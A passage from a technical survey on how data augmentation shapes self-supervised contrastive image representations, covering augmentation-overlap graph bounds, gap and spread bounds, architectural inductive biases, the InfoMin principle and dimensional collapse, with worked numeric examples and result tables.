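where H(q) is the entropy of q, a measure of how spread out it is. The two sides are equal only if p = q. A network that fully minimises the loss therefore gives the same output for an image and a recoloured copy, however large the network is. Extra capacity could even help it get closer to that point. Purushwalkam and Gupta raised this possibility when they suggested that cropping cluttered scenes might do limited harm partly because networks were too weak to match such different crops. They did not test it.

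This argument applies only to the output that enters the loss. Earlier layers can keep more information, and they have more capacity in a larger network, so answering the question requires experiments.

Tripling the width of Ericsson and Gouk's encoder raised its CelebA face score from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered its 300W score from 0.47 to 0.42. A ResNet-50 of normal width, trained without crops and flips, scored 0.68 on 300W, so changing the augmentation helped far more on that task than widening the encoder.

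Newer work on colour is more favourable to large models. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, collected photographs of 708 kinds of object that have a typical colour, such as bananas. They trained linear probes to name the colour from DINOv2's features, then tested them on kinds of object that the probes had not seen. These are the results from the best layer of each model:

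| DINOv2 model | Parameters | Colour images | Grey images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 22 million | 71.1% | 46.2% | 24.9 |
| Base | 86 million | 77.0% | 48.6% | 28.4 |
| Large | 304 million | 79.4% | 51.0% | 28.4 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 80.6% | 51.8% | 28.8 |

Larger models did better on colour images, but they also did better on grey ones, where the probe had to rely on clues such as the object's type or texture. More than half of the 9.5-point gain from the smallest model to the largest also appeared on the grey images. The difference between the two columns roughly measures how much seeing the colour helped, and it hardly grew beyond the base model. Even the largest model misidentified the colour of about a fifth of the objects when the colour was visible.

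Model size is an even less reliable guide to how much information about rotation a model keeps. *PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) tested 31 pretrained models on 125 objects. For each query image, it ranked 162 rendered views of the same object by how well their patch features matched the query's, and scored the ranking from 0 to 1 by how close the top five views were to the true rotation. On real photographs, the small DINOv3 model, with 21 million parameters, scored 0.777, and the giant DINOv2, about 50 times larger, scored 0.771. The difference is not statistically significant, and it gives no sign that the larger model kept more of this information.

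Results also depended on which layer was used. On rendered images, 22 of the 31 models scored best a little under halfway through the network, and the last layer was almost never the best. On real photographs the best layer was usually later, perhaps because later layers are less sensitive to lighting and background. Mason and colleagues found a similar pattern in tasks involving text. All of their models retained the relevant information in earlier layers, but only DINOv3 and CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, retained it through the last layer. A large model's final embedding may therefore perform poorly on a task even when the model's earlier layers contain the information needed.

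The PoseBench models differ in their data and training loss as well as their augmentations, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation. Even within this one task, the best model varied by object. A large masked autoencoder ranked only about 13th on average, yet it was the best model for 41 of the 125 objects in rendered images and for 30 in real photographs, more often than any other. Mason and colleagues could not recover orientation from a masked autoencoder with a simple classifier, so the information may be easier to use by comparing patches directly. Choosing the best model for each object would have raised the average score on real photographs by 0.066.

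## Theory: how augmentation links examples of the same class

Contrastive training uses no labels and never treats photographs of two different cars as a positive pair. If both are in the same batch, the loss pushes them apart. Yet the embeddings of cars end up close enough together for a linear probe to classify them as cars.

One explanation is that augmentation can make photographs of two different cars look alike. A small crop of each may show only a wheel, and an encoder will probably give two nearly identical wheels nearly the same output. Training also pulls the output for each wheel towards the outputs for other views of the same car, so it indirectly pulls the outputs for the two cars together. If this is right, augmentation can be too weak to create such matches, or so strong that cars start to match trucks.

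### The augmentation graph

*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* turns this idea into mathematics with an augmentation graph. Each point in the graph is an unaltered image. A link joins images x_i and x_j if some pair of augmentations turns them into the same view:

$$t_1(x_i) = t_2(x_j)$$

Training can give two images similar embeddings even if they have no augmented view in common. If image A shares a view with image B, and B shares a different view with image C, training can bring the embeddings of A and C closer by pulling both toward B's.

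In a small example with numbers instead of images, one class contains 0, 1 and 2, and the other contains 10, 11 and 12. Augmentation shifts a number by up to r in either direction, so two numbers share a view if they are at most 2r apart.

| Strength r | Regime | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | No overlap | None |
| 0.5 to below 1 | Intermediate overlap | Neighbours within each class |
| 1 to below 4 | Full overlap | Every pair within each class |
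| 4 or more | Over-overlap | Some pairs from different classes as well |

At r = 0.5, the numbers 0 and 1 share the view 0.5, while 1 and 2 share the view 1.5. An encoder that gives all views of a number the same output must therefore give 0, 1 and 2 the same output, even though 0 and 2 share no view. From r = 0.5 to just below 4, shared views connect the numbers within each class but not the two classes to each other. At r = 4, the numbers 2 and 10 share the view 6, which joins the classes, so a fully invariant encoder would give all six numbers the same output.

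The best strength depends on the labels as well as the inputs. If the task were to tell 0 from 1, any r of 0.5 or more would be too strong.

### Why a low loss is not enough

Wang and Isola's two terms reward alignment (matching outputs for views of the same image) and uniformity (evenly spread outputs). *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* gives a counterexample in which alignment and uniformity are both perfect but the embeddings are useless for classification.

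Suppose augmentation is so weak that no two images share a view. An encoder could then map all views of each image to a single point, chosen at random on the sphere regardless of class. With enough images, every region of the sphere would contain about the same mix of classes, so a classifier would do little better than guessing, or about 10% accuracy for ten classes. This proves that such an encoder exists, but not that ordinary training would find it.

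If each class is connected in the graph, perfect alignment rules out this kind of scattering. The paper proves a more general bound that also allows for imperfect alignment:

$$L_{\text{class}} \leq L_{\text{contr}} + 2D\varepsilon + 4\sqrt{\alpha} + \frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}$$

L_class is the loss of a simple classifier that compares each output with the average output for each class. L_contr is the contrastive loss. Both are shifted by constants so that the numbers of classes and negatives don't affect their scale. The other terms are:

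- D, the graph radius, is the largest number of links needed to get from one image to another of the same class.
- ε, the alignment error, is the largest distance between the outputs for two views of one image.
- α, the label-change rate, is the probability that two views in a positive pair belong to different classes.
- M is the number of negatives, and e is about 2.718.

The term Dε comes from following a path through the graph. In the number example at r = 0.5, a path from a view of 0 to a view of 2 can pass through 0.5 and 1.5. Each of its three steps joins two views of the same number, so each changes the output by at most ε. The whole path changes it by at most 3ε. (The paper counts D steps instead of D + 1, which affects the constant but not the argument.)

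Stronger augmentation shortens the paths, which reduces D. But it can also change labels, which raises α, and it probably makes views harder to align, which raises ε. The bound can therefore improve at first and then get worse as augmentation gets stronger. A lower bound has similar terms. If ε and α are zero and the number of negatives grows without limit, the two bounds meet, and contrastive training becomes equivalent to training this classifier on labels.

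In practice, the bound is very loose. With ten classes, L_class is 0 for guessing and about −0.93 at best. If D is 2, ε is 0.1, α is 1% and there are 510 negatives, the added terms total about 0.92, almost the whole difference between guessing and the best possible result. The theory also leaves out the projector and assumes that the classifier uses the same output as the loss. It helps explain why accuracy might peak, but is less useful for predicting the augmentation strength at which it would.

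### Testing the overlap regimes

The paper derives thresholds for the four regimes by treating each class as a cloud of random points. Intermediate overlap requires only one linked pair, so it does not guarantee a connected class, although the paper states that it does. For example, in a class with points at 0, 1 and 5, r = 0.5 links 0 to 1 but leaves 5 isolated.

A separate theorem estimates the augmentation strength needed to connect the whole class. It predicts that weaker augmentation is enough for larger datasets, because the gaps between neighbours shrink as the number of images grows. The required strength rises with the number of dimensions, because points in high-dimensional spaces tend to be further apart.

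The researchers first tested the theory by training a small network on 5,000 artificial data points from two classes, which occupied opposite patches of a sphere. As augmentation got stronger, accuracy rose and then fell to 50%, which is chance for two classes. Accuracy was highest at an augmentation strength of r = 0.5, where the graph connected the points within each class, with a radius of 2, but kept the two classes separate. At the strongest setting, the graph joined the two classes.

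They then trained encoders on CIFAR-10 with three ranges of crop area. To estimate the links, they made 20 views of each image in a random sample of test images and compared the views using a pretrained network. Two images counted as linked if the similarity of their closest views passed a threshold.

| Crop area | Linear-probe accuracy | Estimated links |
|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | 25% | Most images isolated |
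| 8–100% | 75% | 96.4% within classes |
| 1–3% | 29% | 87.6% between classes |

The pattern fits the theory well. At the strongest setting, the links contained almost no information about class, since random pairs from ten equally common classes would also be mismatched about 90% of the time.

The test has two weaknesses, though. The pretrained network may already have grouped images by class, which would make links within classes more likely. Also, at the strongest setting, the crops from a 32 by 32 pixel image are only about 3 to 6 pixels wide, so the encoder never trained on anything like a whole image. This alone could explain much of the drop in accuracy.

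Another measure, the average confusion ratio, needs no similarity threshold. It is the share of views that are closer to some view of another image than to the furthest view of their own image. Measured before training, the ratio kept rising with crop strength, while accuracy after training rose and then fell. As the theory predicts, more overlap was not always better.

The contrastive loss predicted accuracy poorly. Across most of the augmentation settings compared, it stayed between 4.8 and 5.0 while linear-probe accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. This fits the argument that a low loss is not enough for high accuracy, although losses from different augmentations aren't strictly comparable because the matching tasks differ.

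### Using distances instead of exact matches

Two real photographs almost never produce exactly the same view. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* therefore replaces links with distances. Its bound uses two quantities:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{a'} \lVert f(a(x)) - f(a'(x'))\rVert\right]$$

$$\text{spread} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a,a'} \lVert f(a(x)) - f(a'(x))\rVert\right]$$

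Here x and x′ are different images of the same class, and a and a′ are augmentations. The gap measures how close a view of one image can get to some view of the other. The spread is the largest distance between two views of the same image. The bound is

$$R_{\text{class}} \leq \frac{1}{1-p}\left[R_{\text{contr}} - pC + \text{gap} + 5 \times \text{spread}\right]$$

where R_class and R_contr are the average classification and contrastive losses, p is the probability that at least one negative has the same class as x, and C corrects for such negatives. The factor of 5 falls to 1 if each unaltered image's embedding equals the average embedding of its views.

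Stronger augmentation tends to reduce the gap and increase the spread. In the number example, at r = 0.25, the average distance from a view of 0 to the nearest view of 1 (the gap) is 0.75, and the maximum distance between two views of 0 (the spread) is 0.5. At r = 0.4, the gap is 0.6 and the spread is 0.8. The sum rises from 1.25 to 1.4 because, in these raw distances, the spread grows more than the gap shrinks. Whether stronger augmentation improves the bound therefore depends on how the encoder changes the distances.

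To explain the effect of cropping, the paper treats an image as a collection of meaningful parts. A small crop of a car is more likely to show only a wheel or a windscreen. Another car probably has a similar part, so the gap shrinks. But two small crops of the same car are also more likely to show different parts, so the spread grows.

Colour changes can reduce the gap further by making a dark wheel match a lighter one. They help less when a crop contains several parts, because one colour change cannot make them all match. The paper suggests this partly explains why colour distortion alone gave only 18.8% accuracy in the SimCLR study, compared with 56.3% when combined with cropping.

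In the graph theory, strong augmentation does harm by linking different classes, while in the distance bound it does harm by spreading the views of each image farther apart. The bound has no separate term for how close different classes become, even though small crops can also make classes look alike. For example, a crop that shows only a wheel could come from a car or a truck.

The researchers tested the trade-off with SimCLR and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They varied either the range of crop sizes or the probability of colour jitter, and trained each encoder for 1,000 epochs. As augmentation got stronger, the gap shrank and the spread grew, both in the pixels and in the embeddings, although training reduced both distances. On both datasets, the setting with the smallest sum of gap and spread also had the highest linear-probe accuracy.

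That makes the sum a promising guide for choosing augmentation strength, but the bound is again very loose. The CIFAR-100 runs used batches of 1,024 images from 100 equally common classes. The probability that none of the other 1,023 images shares a given image's class is about 0.00003, so the factor 1/(1 − p) is roughly 29,000. The paper notes that other treatments of same-class negatives could replace this part of the bound. The tested sum also leaves out the contrastive loss and weights the two distances equally, which requires the extra assumption about average embeddings.

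### How much do real views overlap?

Near matches can be enough if similar inputs get similar outputs. Suppose the encoder's output never changes by more than c times the change in its input, and linked images have views within a distance δ of each other. Two images joined by D links then have outputs that differ by at most

$$(D+1)\varepsilon + Dc\delta$$

When the matches are exact, δ is zero and only the alignment error remains. Otherwise, the result also depends on c, a property of the encoder. Augmentation and loss alone therefore can't determine which images group together.

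*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) makes a stronger form of this objection. Inductive biases are the tendencies of an architecture or training method to favour some solutions over others. Saunshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from one class had produced a given view. Accuracy on new views was above 99.5%, even with SimCLR's full augmentations, so the network rarely confused views of different images.

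If views of different images never overlap, randomly swapping a good encoder's outputs between images doesn't change the loss, because each image's views stay as close together as before and the overall set of outputs is the same. But the outputs no longer relate to the classes. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a guarantee based only on the augmentations, the loss and the embedding's size is therefore nearly useless when the embedding has few dimensions compared with the number of images.

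Slight overlap doesn't help much. They examine an influential 2021 bound by HaoChen and co-authors that divides the label-change rate by a measure of graph connectivity, λ. If a classifier could identify the source image with error rate η, then

$$\lambda \leq \frac{2\eta}{1-d/N}$$

for N images and d-dimensional embeddings. If the 0.5% error rate held across all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a 512-dimensional embedding would have a λ of at most about 0.01. Dividing by λ would then multiply the label-change rate by about 100, so even a 1% rate would allow an error near 100%.

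The near-perfect identification of views is compatible with the CIFAR-10 links in the overlap study, because two wheels can differ in enough small details for a classifier to tell them apart and still have similar embeddings in a pretrained network. The results suggest that exact overlap is rare and that grouping depends heavily on which differences an encoder is invariant to.

### Why architecture matters

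A simple example from Saunshi and colleagues shows how much the encoder can matter. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and a few of its entries determine the label. Augmentation shrinks all the other entries by the same random factor. Their signs stay the same, so each view determines the original input, and views of different inputs never overlap.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
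| Best possible solution | 4.939 | 100% |
| Bad solution with the same loss | 4.939 | 50% |
| Neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Neural network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear encoder had the highest loss and the best accuracy of the three trained encoders. It was too simple to learn the complicated solutions that lower the loss without helping to predict the label. Weight decay, which discourages large weights, had a similar effect on the neural network.

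The same problem occurs with real images. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR's full augmentations, a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer reached similar accuracy at a given contrastive loss. Their accuracies differed more without cropping, or without both cropping and flipping. In a further test, each image had a few pseudorandom pixels added so that views of different images could never match. The vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer, which has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network, achieved a low loss but did little better than guessing. The ResNet-18 had a higher loss but still classified images well.

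Strong augmentation may therefore make the choice of architecture less important, because it removes some of the easy ways to match views. But Saunshi and colleagues deliberately altered the training procedure and still found encoders with low loss and poor accuracy, even with the full SimCLR augmentations.

The same issue arose with news articles. A model that ignored word order classified them with about 90% accuracy under each of four kinds of augmentation. A transformer, and in some cases a recurrent network, could reach a low contrastive loss but classify the articles less accurately.

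Some newer theory includes the architecture from the start. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, show that an encoder with limited capacity can recover groups that suit its architecture and ignore other groups in the data. Its embeddings can therefore have far fewer dimensions than the data has clusters. This partly answers the objection about overlap, because it explains how training can find useful groups when the graph alone would allow many others.

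Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, study when contrastive training can recover all the underlying factors that produced the data, including the distances between them. Their condition requires augmentation to be able to vary every factor. If augmentation leaves some factors fixed, an encoder can lower the loss by shrinking the factors that do vary, which distorts the distances.

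They tested this on points from a sphere, transformed in five ways. When positive pairs varied in every coordinate, a general-purpose network recovered the original points with an R² of at least 0.99. When one coordinate stayed fixed, R² fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the transformations and to 0.72 for the fifth. Encoders designed to reverse the transformation still reached at least 0.88 in the four cases where one could be built.

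Recovering every factor calls for different augmentations than grouping images by class. An augmentation that can change every factor can also change the class, for example by turning a dog into a cat, so the condition above doesn't mean that augmentation for classification should vary everything.

The CIFAR-10 results of Zaliaduonis and colleagues are easier to compare with the earlier work. They trained a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and a plain neural network that treats an image as a list of numbers, all with about 11 million parameters. The ResNet performed best and the plain network worst under each set of augmentations, and the difference between them was larger when the researchers removed cropping from the full set. The plain network performed barely better with the full set than with cropping alone.

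### What an ideal probe can tell apart

A fully invariant encoder gives linked images the same embedding, so all images in a connected component of the graph share one embedding. No probe, however powerful, can tell those images apart. A probe can therefore solve a downstream task only if all images within each component have the same label.

Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues, in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, work out what an ideal encoder would look like under this assumption. For linear probes, it must meet three conditions:

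- It gives all inputs in a group the same embedding.
- A linear classifier can identify the group from the embedding.
- The embeddings vary in at least G − 1 dimensions, where G is the number of groups.

The last condition ensures that a linear probe can combine the groups in any way a task requires. If four groups sit at the corners of a square, with cats opposite dogs and oranges opposite lemons, a straight line can't separate the animals from the fruit. In three dimensions, the groups can form the corners of a triangular pyramid, and a plane can separate any two from the other two.

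Larger groups reduce the number of labels a probe needs, because one labelled example is enough for a whole group. If the groups are equally common, the worst-case expected error after n labelled examples is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)^n$$

This is the probability that a new input comes from a group with no labelled example. In the number example, weak augmentation leaves six groups, so four labelled examples give a worst-case error of about 48%. Once augmentation connects each class, there are two groups, and the worst-case error falls to about 6%. At r = 4 there is one group, and the formula gives zero. But the formula no longer applies to separating the two classes, because the group contains both.

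According to the theory, the best augmentation is therefore the strongest one that doesn't change the labels. Dubois and colleagues tested this on TinyImageNet with augmentation at 25%, 50%, 100% and 200% of the standard strength. Stronger augmentation helped probes learn from fewer labels. In a separate comparison, it raised linear-probe accuracy from 48.7% to 51.0% for a contrastive method and from 49.2% to 50.6% for a method without negatives. The tests stopped at twice the standard strength, so they don't show at what strength the benefit ends.

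The theory treats an augmentation as either preserving labels or not, which is much stricter than real training requires. At the best crop setting in the CIFAR-10 overlap test, 3.6% of the estimated links joined different classes. Linear-probe accuracy was still 75%, although even a few such links could merge whole classes if the encoder were fully invariant along every link.

The likely reason is that trained encoders are only partly invariant. Links within classes outnumbered links between them by about 27 to 1, so training mostly pulled together images of the same class. The uniformity term also discourages the encoder from giving every image the same output. Partial invariance can therefore be useful, because it lets the encoder benefit from the many links within classes without giving identical outputs to images joined by the few links between classes.

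## Theory: which features survive stronger augmentation

The augmentation graph shows which images a fully invariant encoder would have to map to the same embedding. Trained encoders are only partly invariant, so they keep some of the features that augmentation disturbs and lose others. Several theories predict which features they keep, mostly for linear models or close relatives, which can be solved exactly.

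### The InfoMin principle

Tian and colleagues explain the peaks in their sweeps with mutual information. The mutual information I(a; b) is the amount by which knowing b reduces uncertainty about a. It is zero if the two are unrelated. For an image x with label y, their proposition states that the best views x₁ and x₂ solve

$$\min_{x_1,x_2} I(x_1;x_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(x_1;y)=I(x_2;y)=I(x;y)$$

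Each view should contain all the image's information about the label, and the views should share as little else as possible. Tian and colleagues call this the InfoMin principle.

Suppose each image shows one of four shapes in one of eight colours, with every combination equally common. Naming the shape takes 2 bits of information.

| What the views share | Shared information | Result for naming shapes |
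|---|---|---|
| Whether the shape is round or angular | 1 bit | Missing information |
| Shape | 2 bits | Sweet spot |
| Shape and colour | 5 bits | Excess noise |
| Colour only | 3 bits | Nothing useful |

The first three rows are Tian and colleagues' three regimes. Excess information is harmful because a classifier with few labelled examples can mistake an irrelevant feature for a useful one. In the last row, the views share more than the 2 bits the task needs, but they share the wrong bits. Tian and colleagues therefore treat the inverted U as an upper limit on accuracy, which views reach only if they share the right information.

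A weakness of the proposition is that it requires knowing the task in advance. If the task were to name colours, the last row would be the sweet spot, but nothing in the unlabelled images would show that the task had changed.

The other weak point is an assumption about the encoder f. Tian and colleagues call an encoder sufficient if it loses nothing that the views share:

$$I(f(x_1);x_2)=I(x_1;x_2)$$

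The proposition assumes a minimal sufficient encoder, which keeps all the information the views share and as little else as possible. But an encoder that copies its input is also sufficient, so a sufficient encoder need not discard anything. SimCLR's encoder still held information about rotation after training on rotated views, so it was not minimal. Encoders can also fail to be sufficient. In the moving-digit experiment, an encoder whose views shared the digit, its position and the background lost nearly all information about the digit. A theory of what survives therefore has to explain which shared features an encoder keeps when it doesn't keep them all.

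### A linear example

Suppose shape and colour are two independent numbers, each averaging zero over all images. A feature's variance v measures how widely it differs from image to image. Augmentation adds separate random noise of variance n to the feature in each view. The views have the feature in common but not the noise, so the correlation between them is

$$\rho = \frac{v}{v+n}$$

Now take an encoder with a single output z, which is a weighted sum of the two features. To rule out collapse, fix the variance of z at 1. The average squared difference between the outputs for two views is then 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between those outputs. If colour contributes a share p of the variance of z,

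$$r = p\,\rho_{\text{colour}} + (1-p)\,\rho_{\text{shape}}$$

This is an average of the two correlations, so it is highest when p is 0 or 1. The best encoder keeps the more correlated feature and drops the other completely.

Let shape have variance 4 and noise 1, which gives a correlation of 0.8, and let colour have variance 9.

| Colour noise n | Colour correlation | Feature the encoder keeps |
|---|---|---|
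| 1 | 0.90 | Colour |
| 2.25 | 0.80 | Either (a tie) |
| 4 | 0.69 | Shape |
| 9 | 0.50 | Shape |

As colour noise passes 2.25, the encoder becomes useful for a task that depends on shape and useless for one that depends on colour. Real sweeps change more gradually, probably because images have many features, which the encoder gains or loses at different strengths. Once the encoder in the example has dropped colour, more colour noise does not affect the shape task. If accuracy in a real sweep falls again at very strong settings, the task probably needs some colour information, or the colour changes also disturb useful features such as edges.

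*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for linear encoders whose k outputs must be uncorrelated and have variance 1. The best encoder keeps the k combinations of features with the highest correlation between views, whether or not the original features are independent.

Augmentation that is too weak can leave this ranking undecided. If neither feature receives any noise, both have a correlation of 1 and the loss does not favour either. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) found the same kind of tie in a more realistic setting, with crops that wrap around the edges of the image, changes in brightness and contrast, and a blur that removes only the finest detail. An encoder can ignore all of these by measuring how strongly certain spatial frequencies (coarse or fine patterns) appear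 in the image. Any choice of frequencies that survive the blur gives the lowest possible loss, so there is no reason to expect the encoder to learn ones that help recognition. Torralba and Weiss therefore argue that harder augmentations are needed to learn useful features. Adding noise, for example, breaks the tie because no simple network can remove it completely.

### How much room the encoder has

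With two outputs instead of one, the linear encoder represents shape in one and colour in the other at any finite noise level. Raising the colour noise from 1 to 4 no longer removes colour. The same augmentation can therefore remove a feature from a small encoder's output and leave it intact in a larger encoder's.

Stronger noise still makes colour less prominent. The colour output has a total variance of 1, of which a fraction ρ comes from colour and the rest from augmentation noise. On unaltered images, without this noise, the output's variance is only ρ, which falls from 0.69 at n = 4 to 0.2 at n = 36. A linear probe can still recover colour exactly, but as the noise increases, colour has less influence on which images count as similar in a nearest-neighbour test. Performance on the two tests can therefore peak at different augmentation strengths.

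Demirel and colleagues describe a related trade-off in *λ-JEPA*. They split the variation in an embedding into differences between images and differences between views of one image, which they call augmentation thickness. They prove that too much thickness obscures the differences between images, while too little can remove variation that a task needs. Minimising thickness is therefore not always best, even when the encoder separates images well.

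Actual losses don't give every output the same variance. Torralba and Weiss derived the best final layer for a contrastive loss that limits the total variance, assuming a very large batch, Gaussian outputs, and fixed earlier layers. Their solution gives variance first to the features that augmentation changes least relative to their natural variation, and then gradually to others. The variance usually runs out before every feature has received some, so features can disappear even when the encoder has enough outputs for all of them.

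### Dimensional collapse

When this happens, the outputs vary in fewer dimensions than are available. This is called dimensional collapse, and it is milder than complete collapse. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) reports it in SimCLR. After 100 epochs of training on ImageNet, the projector's 128-dimensional output hardly varied in some directions, even though negative examples should push outputs apart.

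To explain this, they studied a single linear layer, z = Wx, with noise as the augmentation and InfoNCE as the loss. They did not rescale the outputs to a fixed length. During training, the weights W change at the rate

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX, \qquad X = \hat\Sigma_0 - \hat\Sigma_1$$

$$\hat\Sigma_0 = \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}(x_i-x_j)(x_i-x_j)^\top, \qquad \hat\Sigma_1 = \sum_i (1-p_{ii})(x_i'-x_i)(x_i'-x_i)^\top$$

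Here x_i and x_i′ are the two views of image i, p_ij is the probability the model assigns to image j as the match for i, and p_ii is the probability it assigns to the correct match. The first matrix measures how much images differ from one another in each direction, and the second measures how much augmentation changes each image. If X stays fixed and has a negative eigenvalue, the weights along the corresponding eigenvector shrink exponentially towards zero. Collapse therefore occurs when the variation from augmentation outweighs the differences between images in at least one direction.

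The assumption that X stays fixed matters because the probabilities in X change with the weights. Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues (2022) argue in *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?* that collapse does not occur in this setting. When the weights are close to zero, all outputs are nearly identical, so every p_ij is about 1/N for N images. For a feature with variance v and noise n, the squared difference averages 2(v + n) between views of different images and 2n between views of the same image. The noise therefore pushes outputs apart as much as it pulls them together, and only the push from the feature remains. As a result, the weights start growing again before they reach zero.

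The two papers may disagree less than it seems. In Ziyin and colleagues' approximate solution for Gaussian data, the variance a feature contributes to the output on unaltered images is ρ²/2. For colour, this is 0.24 at n = 4 and 0.02 at n = 36. The variance never reaches zero, but strong enough noise makes it too small to notice.

Small changes to the loss do allow complete removal of a feature:

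| Loss | A feature disappears if |
|---|---|
| Plain InfoNCE | Never, at any finite noise |
| Partner has weight α in the denominator | (1 − α)n/N ≥ v |
| The same, with weight decay γ | (1 − α)n/N + γ ≥ v |
| The term that spreads outputs has weight β | (1 − β)n ≥ v |

The second condition is hard to meet because, with α = 0 and 256 images, the noise variance would have to be 256 times the feature's own. Ziyin and colleagues identify SimCLR with α = 0, but SimCLR's published loss keeps the partner in the denominator, so plain InfoNCE (α = 1) is a closer match. With plain InfoNCE and weight decay, a feature disappears if its variance is no greater than γ, however weak the augmentation.

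SimCLR also rescales its outputs to a fixed length, which makes features compete. Ziyin and colleagues approximate this by fixing the average squared length at 1. For plain InfoNCE, their solution gives each of the d surviving features a share of the output variance equal to

$$\frac{1}{d} + \frac{\rho_i-\bar\rho}{2}$$

where ρ̄ is the average correlation of those features. With only shape and colour, both shares are always positive. But suppose colour competes with nine features that each have a correlation of 0.8. Its share reaches zero when its correlation falls to 0.58, which takes a noise variance of about 6.6. That is less than colour's own variance of 9. A feature can therefore disappear even if it varies more than the noise does, just because enough other features are more stable. In one of their simulations, the weakest features likewise disappeared at noise well below their natural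 variation.

### Whether collapse does harm

Losing a dimension helps if it represents something irrelevant to the task. Ziyin and colleagues tested this using the last loss in the table, with β = 0.5, and two features, only one of which determined the label. When the noise affected only the irrelevant feature, task error fell once that feature disappeared. When the noise affected both features equally, error rose as features disappeared.

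In the shape and colour example, equal noise can do harm. At β = 0.5, a feature disappears once its noise reaches twice its variance, so shape disappears at n = 8 and colour at n = 18. If both receive the same noise, shape disappears first, even when the task depends on it.

Collapse at the projector's output also does not always reach the encoder. In the CIFAR-100 experiment by Cosentino and colleagues, stronger augmentation lowered the rank of the linear projector, so it passed on fewer directions of the embedding. The embeddings still varied in nearly all 512 dimensions at all three augmentation strengths, and the strongest setting gave the best accuracy. Jing and colleagues found that the encoder's output did collapse when they trained SimCLR without a projector. Linear-probe accuracy was 51.5%, compared with 66.5% with the usual projector. Applying the loss to only part of the embedding,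 still without a projector, prevented the collapse and raised accuracy to 62.7%.

A network's output can also be low-dimensional for reasons other than overly strong augmentation. Jing and colleagues show that a network with two linear layers can lose dimensions even under weak augmentation. Each layer's weights in a given direction grow in proportion to the other layer's, so directions that start small fall far behind. The loss function also matters. Dizayee (2026), in *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*, kept the augmentation fixed and changed the weight of the VICReg term that keeps each output dimension varied. On CIFAR-10, linear-probe accuracy was 89.6% at a weight of 1 and 76.6% at 0.01. At 0.003, training collapsed completely.

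### Matching augmentation to irrelevant features

Van Assel and colleagues divide image features into relevant ones, which the task needs, and irrelevant ones, such as the background. They work out when a linear encoder with just enough outputs for the relevant features will keep exactly those.

With enough labelled data, supervised training succeeds under any augmentation, because the model is trained on many images with the same label and different backgrounds and so learns to ignore the background. Self-supervised training has no labels, so even with unlimited data it succeeds only if augmentation disturbs the irrelevant features enough.

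For joint-embedding methods, every irrelevant feature must have a lower correlation between views than every relevant one. With shape as the relevant feature, the threshold is again a colour noise of 2.25. General-purpose noise that also affects shape makes the requirement stricter, because it lowers the correlation that colour must fall below.

Reconstruction methods rank features differently. An encoder with one output reduces the reconstruction error most by keeping the feature with the highest value of

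$$\frac{v^2}{v+n} = v\rho$$

The extra factor v favours features that vary widely, since they account for more of the error. For shape, the value is 16/5 = 3.2. The noise needed to make each method drop colour therefore depends on how strong colour is:

| Variance of colour | Noise needed, joint embedding | Noise needed, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | None |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 2.25 | 16.3 |

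If colour varies less than shape, reconstruction needs less help from augmentation than joint embedding does, because it would mostly ignore colour anyway. Joint embedding needs much less help than reconstruction if colour varies more than shape. Van Assel and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is suitable when irrelevant features are weak and little is known beforehand about which augmentations are good, and that joint embedding is suitable when irrelevant features are strong.

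Their experiments with linear models on handwritten digits with added noise matched these predictions. They also tested deep networks on ImageNet-100 with pixelation, noise or blur at increasing severity. From the mildest level to the harshest, linear-probe accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% of its initial value for a masked autoencoder, 12.4% for BYOL and 10.5% for DINO. This agrees with the theory but is weaker support than the linear experiments, because the methods differ in more than their type of loss. In a more direct test on CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, adding mild fog to VICReg's augmentations made the classes easier to tell apart in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings.

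The zebrafish embeddings that grouped by microscope look like a real example of augmentations mismatched to an irrelevant feature. If the theory applies there, more images from the same microscopes would not have solved the problem.

Matching augmentation to irrelevant features requires knowing which features are irrelevant. In a small example from Esser and colleagues, points lie on two intersecting discs, one for each class, and only 15 points have labels. One augmentation rotates each point within its own disc. VICReg with this augmentation nearly separated the classes after training on 1,000 unlabelled points, but choosing the right rotation requires knowing which class a point belongs to. Randomly hiding coordinates, which requires no such knowledge, also nearly separated the classes, so a perfect match is evidently not always necessary.

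### One transformation can be enough

In *A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning*, Feigin, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2024) start from the embeddings they want and work out which augmentation would produce them. They use kernel models, which convert each input into a long list of fixed features and learn a linear function of those features.

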